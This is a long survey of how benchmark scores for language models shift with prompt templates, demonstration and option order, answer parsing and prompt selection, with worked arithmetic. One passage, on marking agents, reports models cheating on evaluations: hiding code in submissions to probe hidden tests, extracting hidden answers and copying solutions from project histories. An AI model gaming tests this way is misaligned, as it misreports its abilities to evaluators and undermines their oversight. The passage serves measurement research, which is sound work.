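Zhao and colleagues give an example with two demonstrations, "Subpar acting" (negative) followed by "Beautiful film" (positive). When the input was "N/A", GPT-3 assigned a probability of 61.8% to positive and 38.2% to negative. If it then assigned 58% to positive and 42% to negative for a lukewarm review, the uncorrected answer would be "positive". Dividing each probability by the corresponding one for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the corrected answer would be "negative". The correction raises the threshold for a positive label from 50% to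 61.8%.

Zhao et al. (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimated the model's bias toward each answer by averaging over three content-free inputs, then corrected for it. The gains reached 30 points, but their size depended on how biased the uncorrected prompt was. With four demonstrations, GPT-3 175B rose from 61.0% to 85.9% on AG News, a news-topic task, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% on SST-2. Calibration needs access to label probabilities. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, compared it with other methods and found that the template still mattered.

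### What demonstrations teach

A model that copies labels from its demonstrations may be learning little from the examples themselves. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving models 16 demonstrations and replacing each correct label with a random one. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still generally did better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

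Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated text collection, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way, but it still worked better than leaving the labels out. Much of the benefit of demonstrations therefore came from showing the model which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how inputs and labels are laid out. A zero-shot baseline lacks all of this, so a method that adds solved examples may gain points simply by specifying the format.

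The finding has limits. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, so it made some use of the pairing of inputs with labels. The experiments also included no tasks in which the model writes out a solution. *Order Matters*, a later study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), suggests that the content of the examples matters more on such tasks. On GSM8K, the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.2 points when the examples were changed and 1.4 points when they were reordered. On the classification tasks, the two effects were nearly equal.

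### Demonstration order in newer models

Li and colleagues drew ten sets of demonstrations per task, arranged each set in ten orders and scored every combination on 500 questions. The prompts contained 8 to 28 demonstrations. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Reordering the same examples (points) | Changing the examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
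| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Averaged across all 15 models, reordering the examples gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing them gave 2.3. These are far below the 10 or so points that GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 showed on SST-2, though the tasks and the number of demonstrations differ. Reordering had a much larger effect in some cases, such as on DBPedia, where the standard deviation was 6.1 points for GPT-5 nano and 8.8 for Llama 3 8B. The two distilled DeepSeek models varied the most, so training on long reasoning did not make them stable. Li and colleagues did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so the effect in the strongest models is an open question.

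They also searched for good orders by scoring 128 of them on a separate development set with known answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the top-scoring order reached 61.3% on GSM8K, against 58.9% for the average order. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy, but an average order is often not far behind. On a set of newspaper topics, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 62.5% across orders and reached 66.5% with the best one, so the average was 94% of the maximum.

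The orders that scored best on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored no better than random orders on GSM8K.

### Preferring a letter or preferring a position

In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options also needs checking. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. For each question, they looked for an order that produced a right answer and an order that produced a wrong one. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, 97.3% with the most favorable orders and 84.2% with the least favorable. InstructGPT scored 98.7% with the most favorable orders and 24.6% with the least favorable.

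These gaps are upper bounds because they assume someone who knows the answers and picks a different order for each question. No single run of the benchmark would produce them. Each gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. For GPT-4, that share is 13% on the puzzles and 53% on abstract algebra.

A more realistic test puts every correct answer at the same letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test on MMLU with no demonstrations in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*.

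| Model | Original (%) | All at A (%) | All at B (%) | All at C (%) | All at D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When the right answers are all at A, Llama-30B beats GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 leads by 14 points on the original test. The favored position differed between models, and *SCOPE* (2025) found the same in later chat models. GPT and Llama models leaned toward the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku leaned toward the last. A test with too many right answers at A would therefore help some models and hurt others.

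A model that picks A too often may favor the letter or the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two explanations in GPT-3.5 by measuring how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. On the ordinary test, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labeled B, D, A, C in order, it was 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out the option, it fell to 1.0. GPT-3.5 was therefore mainly favoring letters, but Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still clearly favored certain positions after the letters were removed.

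Removing the letters from the answer options is a poor remedy for open models, because strong models score worse in the resulting cloze format. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step reduced the variation, but only to 4.5 points.

### Rotating the options

Four answer options can be ordered in 24 ways, but four rotations are enough to put each option at each letter once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this rotation test on Phi-3-mini with a question that asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. The correct answer is heat.

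| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
| 1 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |
| 2 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A (solar) |
| 3 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A (light) |

The ordinary benchmark credits the model with a right answer, although it picks A whatever A contains. Ok and colleagues count such a question as a flip, because the chosen option changes, and call the share of such questions the flip rate. A question without a flip lands once on each letter over the four rotations, so only flips can make the letter counts uneven. This gives an exact identity:

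$$\text{unevenness of the letters chosen} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}.$$

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and skew is the same measure computed only on the questions whose answers flip. A model with many flips spread over all letters can have the same overall unevenness as a model with few flips that all go to A.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2 families, by reading the probability of each answer letter. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter marked the right answer. PriDe, a correction by Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's letter preference by rotating the options in 5% of the questions, then divides it out, much like contextual calibration. It cut the variation to 9.6 points but didn't change the flip rate,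 which is how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. Another remedy asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This cut the variation to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

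### Option order in newer models

Shuffling the answer options has little effect on the overall accuracy of the strongest recent models. In Ku's experiments with the law school admission test, it changed the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.1 points each. However, if a model answers a question differently in two runs, it must be wrong in at least one of them. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%, so it could have changed its answer on at most 2.5% of the questions, and a harder test would better show how often shuffling changes a model's answers.

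Small reasoning models in the same study changed 25% to 30% of their answers, about as often for the better as for the worse. Ku attributes this to randomness in the replies. But order sensitivity that helps on some questions and hurts on others would produce the same pattern, and only repeated runs in an unchanged order could distinguish the two.

Other tests from 2026 show that the effect of option order depends heavily on the task. When *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in three small classification sets, Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items, but these sets were easy, with accuracy above 96%. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options that the model had effectively ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. A preference for certain letters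 or positions cannot explain this, because the plausible options stayed where they were.

As with changes of format, flips on individual items can cancel out in the total. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports how often a model declined to choose an answer on a test of social bias. The overall rate estimated from one fixed rotation of the answer options was off by only 0.21 points, yet 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and a refusal to choose. A claimed gain in accuracy depends on the total, but the flips matter more for a claim about particular questions, such as a list of problems that only the new method solves.

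### How many orders to run

For demonstrations, a reasonable minimum is ten runs each of the method and its baseline, with a newly drawn set in random order for every run. If the standard deviations of Li and colleagues apply, choice and order together give a single run's score a standard deviation of about 3 points at most. At 3 points, the difference between one run of the method and one run of the baseline has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a gain of 5 points is weak evidence of an improvement. Averaging ten runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.3 points.

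The method and the baseline should be tested with the same sets of examples in the same orders. The report should give the mean, standard deviation, and lowest and highest scores, and state whether anyone selected an order. If order alone produces a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten random orders will score about 3 points above the average by chance. If someone selected the order for the method, they should select one for the baseline in the same way, using questions separate from those used for scoring.

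For answer options, one run per rotation is enough, so four options need four runs. The tester should report the mean accuracy, the accuracy for each letter of the right answer, and the flip rate. Accuracy in any two rotations can differ by no more than the flip rate, so if only 2% of answers flip, the choice of rotation cannot explain a 5-point gain. When the model samples its replies, the tester should also repeat one rotation unchanged to see how many answers change without reordering. If four full runs cost too much, rotating a few hundred randomly chosen questions will give a usable estimate of the flip rate.

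Rotating the answer options does not catch every fault in them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with the question text removed and the right answer placed in each slot in turn. Averaging over the slots changed the scores by at most 2.2 points, because the models were recognizing right answers from their wording, which stays the same in every slot.

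## Checking how answers are extracted and marked

A new template or a new order of examples can change a model's answer. It can also change only the wording of the answer, so that the marking rule misses a correct one. Both changes affect the score, and the score alone does not show which one happened.

### One reply, three marks

Take the question about Earth's core, for which the right option is B, iron. Suppose that an instruction-tuned model gets the lettered prompt and replies, "Earth's core consists mostly of iron, with some nickel." Three common marking methods then give these results, with invented probabilities:

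| Method | What the tester checks | Finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern match | The reply, for "Answer:" followed by a letter | No match | Wrong |
| Log-likelihood scoring | The next token after the prompt: "Earth" 0.90, A 0.004, B 0.003, C 0.001, D 0.001 | A beats the other letters | Wrong |
| Judge model | The question, the right answer and the reply | The reply names iron | Right |

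A judge model is a second language model that compares a reply with the answer key. It can make mistakes, such as accepting a reply that names two options. Log-likelihood scoring instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, without using the reply. In this example, the four letters together have less than 1% of the probability, so a slight preference for A decides the mark. If B had had a probability of 0.005, the model would have earned credit for a letter it was very unlikely to write.

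### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were far below those in the model's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. MMLU's original code compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, marks an answer correct only if the model's most probable output is the right letter. The leaderboard's harness, from the research lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text of the option.

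| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7 or 8 points in two columns and trails it by 4 in the third. Scoring whole answers lowered the strong models' scores and raised the weak models' scores above chance, much as the cloze form did on ARC-Challenge. The prompts also differed slightly. The EleutherAI version left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", so the difference in marking may not explain the whole gap.

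The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other on all eight models that Hugging Face compared. Their marks can differ when the most probable token is not a letter, such as "Zygote" in the post's example. The original code still gives credit if the right letter is more probable than the other three, while HELM marks the answer wrong. All three programs used five demonstrations, which show the model that a letter should come next. Without them, the scores from the original code and HELM would probably have been further apart. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their version to match the original code.

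### Right answers that scored zero

The MMLU programs embodied different but defensible choices. On DROP, a reading test whose answers often require counting or sorting, the marking was simply faulty. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, which measures how far the words of the reply overlap with those of the answer key. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the problem, follows a reply that consisted of the right answer, 10, then a blank line and the start of a new passage. It went wrong as follows:

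1. The program split the reply into pieces at spaces and a few other separators. Line breaks were not among them, so "10" and "Passage" stayed together as one piece.
2. It rewrote every piece that was a number in a standard form. The 10 in the answer key became "10.0", but the combined piece in the reply did not count as a number and stayed as it was.
3. A later step removed the line breaks, which left "10" in the reply. This did not match "10.0", so the right answer earned nothing.

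The program also ended each reply at the first period, so a model writing 12.25 stopped at 12, and no model gave a correct decimal answer. Strong models also copied the layout of the demonstrations and wrote a new passage after their answer, and the extra words before the first period lowered their F1. Cutting the stored replies at the first line break instead brought DROP scores into line with other benchmarks but could not restore the missing decimals. A full repair meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and Hugging Face removed DROP instead. The faulty code had closely followed DROP's official scoring program, so using the official program is not a sufficient check.

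The GSM8K evaluation had a similar fault. ArkaAbacus reported in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, that the software stopped a reply at the first colon. Llama 3 models sometimes write a colon in the middle of their working, so the software cut them off before they reached the answer. A prompt that led to fewer colons would therefore raise the score without improving the arithmetic.

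The leaderboard's next math test used 1,324 hard competition problems. Models had to end their replies with the phrase "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and saw five examples of it in the prompt. The software then converted the answer to a symbolic expression and compared it with the key. It could fail at each stage:

| Model's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "So it's 1/9" | The required phrase was missing, so the parser found no answer |
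| "he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | The parser did not look inside the box |
| 100% | The parser could not read the percent sign |
| 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The parser extracted only the 0 |
| 0.333333 for 1/3 | The comparison did not allow for rounding |
| k = 1 for 1 | The comparison did not recognize "k =" |

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that replacing this parser with a better one raised the average score by 4.66 points across all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually put their final answer in a box. Before the change, anyone who found a prompt that made a DeepSeek model end with the required phrase could have reported that the prompt almost tripled the model's math score. A working parser would have produced all or nearly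 all of that gain with the original prompt.

### Does structured output harm reasoning?

Unequal parsing and prompts can also make accuracy appear to fall. Many applications ask a model for structured output, such as JSON, which puts each part of a reply in a named field so that other software can read it. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared structured output with ordinary text on three reasoning tasks and concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning. On Last Letter, which asks the model to join the last letters of several names, Llama 3 8B scored 70.1% in text and 28.0% in JSON.

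In the paper's own data, the gaps between text and JSON scores appear to have several causes. Only 0.15% of Llama's JSON replies on Last Letter were unreadable, so parsing failures cannot explain that gap. They do explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's drop on GSM8K, from 86.5% in text to 23.4% in JSON, since 60% of its JSON replies did not parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, the same model scored 87.0%. GPT-3.5 scored below 2% on Last Letter in JSON mode, an interface setting meant to ensure valid JSON. In every reply it filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without the reasoning that came first in its text replies.

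Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from text replies. For comparison, they also marked GSM8K replies with a pattern that accepts only "The final answer is" followed directly by digits, so it would reject "$460".

| Model | Pattern match (%) | Model as parser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.7 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 86.0 |
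| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 52.4 |

Llama 3 8B beats Gemini 1.5 Flash by 21 points with one parser and loses to it by 14 with the other.

dottxt, a structured-generation company with a stake in the answer, published a reply. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt marked Llama 3 8B's stored text outputs for one Last Letter prompt in three ways. A strict pattern marked 35% correct, Tam and colleagues' parser 57%, and a set of looser patterns 61%. All three methods marked the same outputs, so the 26-point range comes entirely from marking. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after reading the outputs that the strict one had missed, so 61% may be slightly too high.

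The prompts were unequal as well. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" but named no tool, did not mention JSON and did not list the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that stated the format and included an example of it. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on Last Letter when software enforced the JSON format and 73% when only the prompt specified it. The difference is six answers out of 150, which is weak evidence that enforcement helps. But the scores do show that JSON need not cause the large loss.

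In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo repeated the experiment with further improvements to the prompts and confirmed the result for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini behaved differently on Shuffled Objects, which requires tracking a series of swaps. With no demonstrations, it scored 95.1% in text and 89.8% when the software enforced a JSON schema. With three demonstrations, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Tam and colleagues had measured 82.9% and 81.8% for this model, so better prompts widened the gap. Castillo's text parser was slightly more lenient because it removed commas and periods at the end of a reply, but that is unlikely to account for the 27-point gap with three demonstrations.

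The general claim that structured output harms reasoning is therefore based on unfair comparisons. Structured output can still lower a particular model's score on a particular task by many points.

### Is format sensitivity an artifact of marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, extend this kind of criticism to research on prompt sensitivity as a whole. They argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid marking rather than from the models. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates, which GPT-4o produced by paraphrasing the original prompts, differ in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format.

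Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation. The range of $n$ scores with standard deviation $s$ is at most $s\sqrt{2n}$, which for these 12 scores is $0.5\sqrt{24}$, or about 2.4 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

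The judge also made rankings more stable. The next table shows how closely the model rankings agreed between templates, measured as the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood or rule-based marking | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
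| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the first three benchmarks, only the four open models had log-likelihood scores, so the fair comparison is the column limited to those four. Its figures are lower than those for all seven models. Adding the three commercial models, which were clearly ahead of the open ones on ARC-Challenge, makes the ranking easier to preserve. With four models, swapping one neighboring pair gives a correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond means the ranking changed considerably. On MATH, the rule-based marking, which simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, was as stable as the judge, so good marking does not always require a second model.

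For the multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues changed both the marking method and what was marked, because the judge marked written replies while log-likelihood scoring compared the probabilities of the options. The experiment therefore does not show that log-likelihood scoring is always unstable. Seleznyov and colleagues found the same Gemma model far more stable under log-likelihood scoring than when it wrote its answers. Their prompts included two demonstrations, which showed the model where the label belonged. The 12 multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues contain no demonstrations, and some ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]", which makes a bare letter an unlikely next token. A mismatch between the answer the template requests and the one the tester scores would explain both results.

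Romanou and colleagues concluded in *Brittlebench* that sensitivity to prompts persists across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings. Part of the disagreement with Hua and colleagues concerns what changes in the prompt. The typing errors in *Brittlebench* alter the question itself, whereas Hua and colleagues' templates leave it intact. However, *Brittlebench* also tested padding, which leaves the question intact too, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points. When a judge marked the same model's answers on ARC-Challenge, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point across Hua and colleagues' templates. Typing errors therefore cannot account for the whole conflict. Having a judge mark the model's free replies to the padded prompts would test whether scoring accounts for the rest.

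A model's average score can also stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked using all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Same mark under all 12 templates (% of questions) | Agreement between templates (Fleiss' κ) | Prompt's share of variance (%) |
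|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86 | 0.77 | 22 |
| OpenbookQA | 80 | 0.73 | 25 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52 | 0.67 | 30 |
| NarrativeQA | 66 | 0.73 | 25 |
| MATH | 68 | 0.79 | 20 |
| SimpleQA | 88 | 0.79 | 19 |

On GPQA-Diamond, 24 of the 50 questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Hua and colleagues read the κ values, a measure of agreement beyond chance, as evidence that templates matter little. The last column converts them to the brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues. With $n$ templates, the conversion is exact:

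$$\text{brittleness score} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\kappa).$$

On a common scale, the findings differ much less than the conclusions. The results range from 19% to 30%. *Brittlebench*, which made harsher changes to the prompt, found more than a quarter for the commercial models and roughly half for most open ones.

The average on ARC-Challenge can stay steady because flips in opposite directions cancel. Gemma 2's 90.3% accuracy implies a total variance of 0.088 per question, of which 22% is about 0.019. If the flips were independent across the test's 1,172 questions, the average would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.019/1172}$, or 0.4 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.5 points, which suggests that any consistent differences between templates are small.

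A lenient judge could also produce stable scores by accepting wrong replies under every template. The evidence is against this on multiple-choice tests. The human markers were told to count ambiguous answers as wrong, and their agreement with the judge, measured by a similar κ, was between 0.98 and 1.00. On NarrativeQA, whose answers are short phrases about a story, it was only 0.67, and the markers agreed with one another no better, so leniency could matter there. The choice of judge can also affect the spread. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, although the averages differed by less than a point.

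Answer flips are the best-supported way to reconcile the findings, and marking explains much of the variation in average scores across templates for instruction-tuned models. A lucky template is unlikely to explain a claimed 5-point gain on ARC-Challenge if written replies are marked well on both sides of the comparison and the standard deviation across templates is 1 point or less.

### Replies that break the requested format

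The largest format effects in a more recent experiment came from replies that the parser could not read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) collected 140,000 replies from four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks. Each question appeared in five formats, including plain text, strict JSON, and fields between markers for the start and end of the answer. The table shows the gap between the best and worst format, averaged over tasks.

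| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the prompt asked for JSON and forbade markdown, Phi-4 still began 85.3% of its replies with a markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. The parser could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Gemma 2 9B's score barely changed between templates when a judge marked its answers, but in this test it lost more than half of the available points in its worst format.

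Mehta also fitted a regression that controls for model, task and format, and found that a 10-point drop in readable replies is associated with an 8.2-point drop in accuracy. This is partly because unreadable replies always count as wrong. If a model gets 80% of its readable answers right, a 10-point rise in unreadable replies lowers its accuracy by about 8 points. The experiment also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for the format that asks for reasoning before the answer. The models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

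The same arithmetic gives a quick test of a claimed gain. Write $A$ for accuracy, $P$ for the share of replies that the parser can read and $a$ for accuracy among those replies. Then

$$A = P \times a.$$

Suppose a baseline scores 50% and a new method scores 62%, but the parser can read only 80% of the baseline's replies, compared with 98% of the new method's, and unreadable replies count as wrong. Among readable replies, the baseline is right 62.5% of the time and the new method 63.3%. The 12-point gain therefore shrinks to 0.8 points if the unreadable replies are right as often as the readable ones. Someone has to read the unreadable replies to check this, because a model may break the required format most often on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

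A parser can also extract the wrong thing without reporting a failure, as the old math parser did with the equation ending in 0. The tester should therefore draw about 100 replies at random from each side and mark them by hand, without knowing which side they came from. If a fault affects 5% of replies, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one case. The tester should then run the same repaired parser on both sides. An exception is a claim about format compliance itself, as when a company needs valid JSON and can't use a reply in any other form.

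### Marking the work of agents

On programming tasks, hidden tests replace the parser, and the agent passes if its code passes them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audits SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real software projects. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents then reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers per task, working separately from the agents, counted 249, or 34.1%. Some tests reject working code because they require implementation details that the task never mentions, such as a particular way of building a feature. Others check too little and accept incomplete code. Some task descriptions omit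 requirements that the tests enforce, and some point the agent toward the wrong behavior. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, counted 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, sometimes because the tests expect exact class names that the agent cannot know.

By the lower of OpenAI's two counts of broken tasks, an agent that failed every broken task could score at most about 73%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 8 points from tasks that the audit considers broken. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. Copying may explain others, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified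 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

How cheating is scored can matter even more than faulty tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model on the same agent software.

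| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this rule can lead to an estimate that is too low. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which makes the interval very wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

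METR also believes that the agent software's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt that encouraged cheating would tend to lower the time horizon under the standard rule and raise it if cheating counted as success, even if the model was no better or worse at solving the tasks honestly.

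## Separating a better method from a luckier prompt

A change to the template, demonstrations or parser alone can move a score by several points. Reporting the best of several prompts therefore raises the score even if the method adds nothing. To judge a claimed gain, a reader needs to know how many prompts the researchers tried for the new method and for the baseline, and which questions they used to choose the best ones.

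### What the best of ten prompts gains for free

Suppose a model's scores under equivalent templates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of $k$ templates will then beat the mean score by $5a_k$ points on average, where $a_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Templates tried ($k$) | $a_k$ | Expected lead over the average template (points) |
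|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

If a researcher reports the best of ten prompts for a new method but tries only one for the baseline, the new method should score 7.7 points higher even if it is no better.

Some of the best template's lead may be real, because some templates suit the model better and will keep their advantage on new questions. The rest is luck, and depends on which questions happened to be in the test. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 3.5 points for 50% accuracy on 200 questions. Ten equally good templates, each tested on its own 200 questions, would still get different scores, and the best would lead the average by about 5.4 points.

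*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for dividing the lead. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, and $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the candidates. Then

$$\text{real lead} = h^2 a_k \sigma, \qquad \text{luck} = (1-h^2)\, a_k \sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured variance is 25. Sampling error on 200 questions accounts for 12.5 of that, so $h^2$ is 0.5, and the winner should lead by only 3.8 points on new questions. With 2,000 questions per template, sampling error would account for just 1.25, and over 90% of the winner's lead would be real. Templates are usually tested on the same questions, which reduces the noise because a hard question lowers all their scores together.

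Keeping a new prompt only if it scores higher than the old one doesn't rule out luck. If a prompt actually lowers the score by 3 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 3 points, the prompt will still appear to help about one time in six. In those cases, it will appear to raise the score by 1.6 points on average, which overstates its true effect by 4.6 points.

### Gains that vanish on new questions

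*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) measured this effect in two programs that improve prompts automatically. GEPA has a language model read records of earlier attempts and rewrite the prompt. SkillOpt edits a page of written advice that goes before each question. Both choose among candidates by their scores on a set of selection questions. The researchers then tested the selected prompts and advice on separate questions drawn from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

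The next table shows the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The luck column gives the median gain in a simulation where no candidate was really better than the starting prompt. Gains are in points on each run's own metric, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Program and test | Selection questions | Candidates | Luck | Gain on selection questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
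| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
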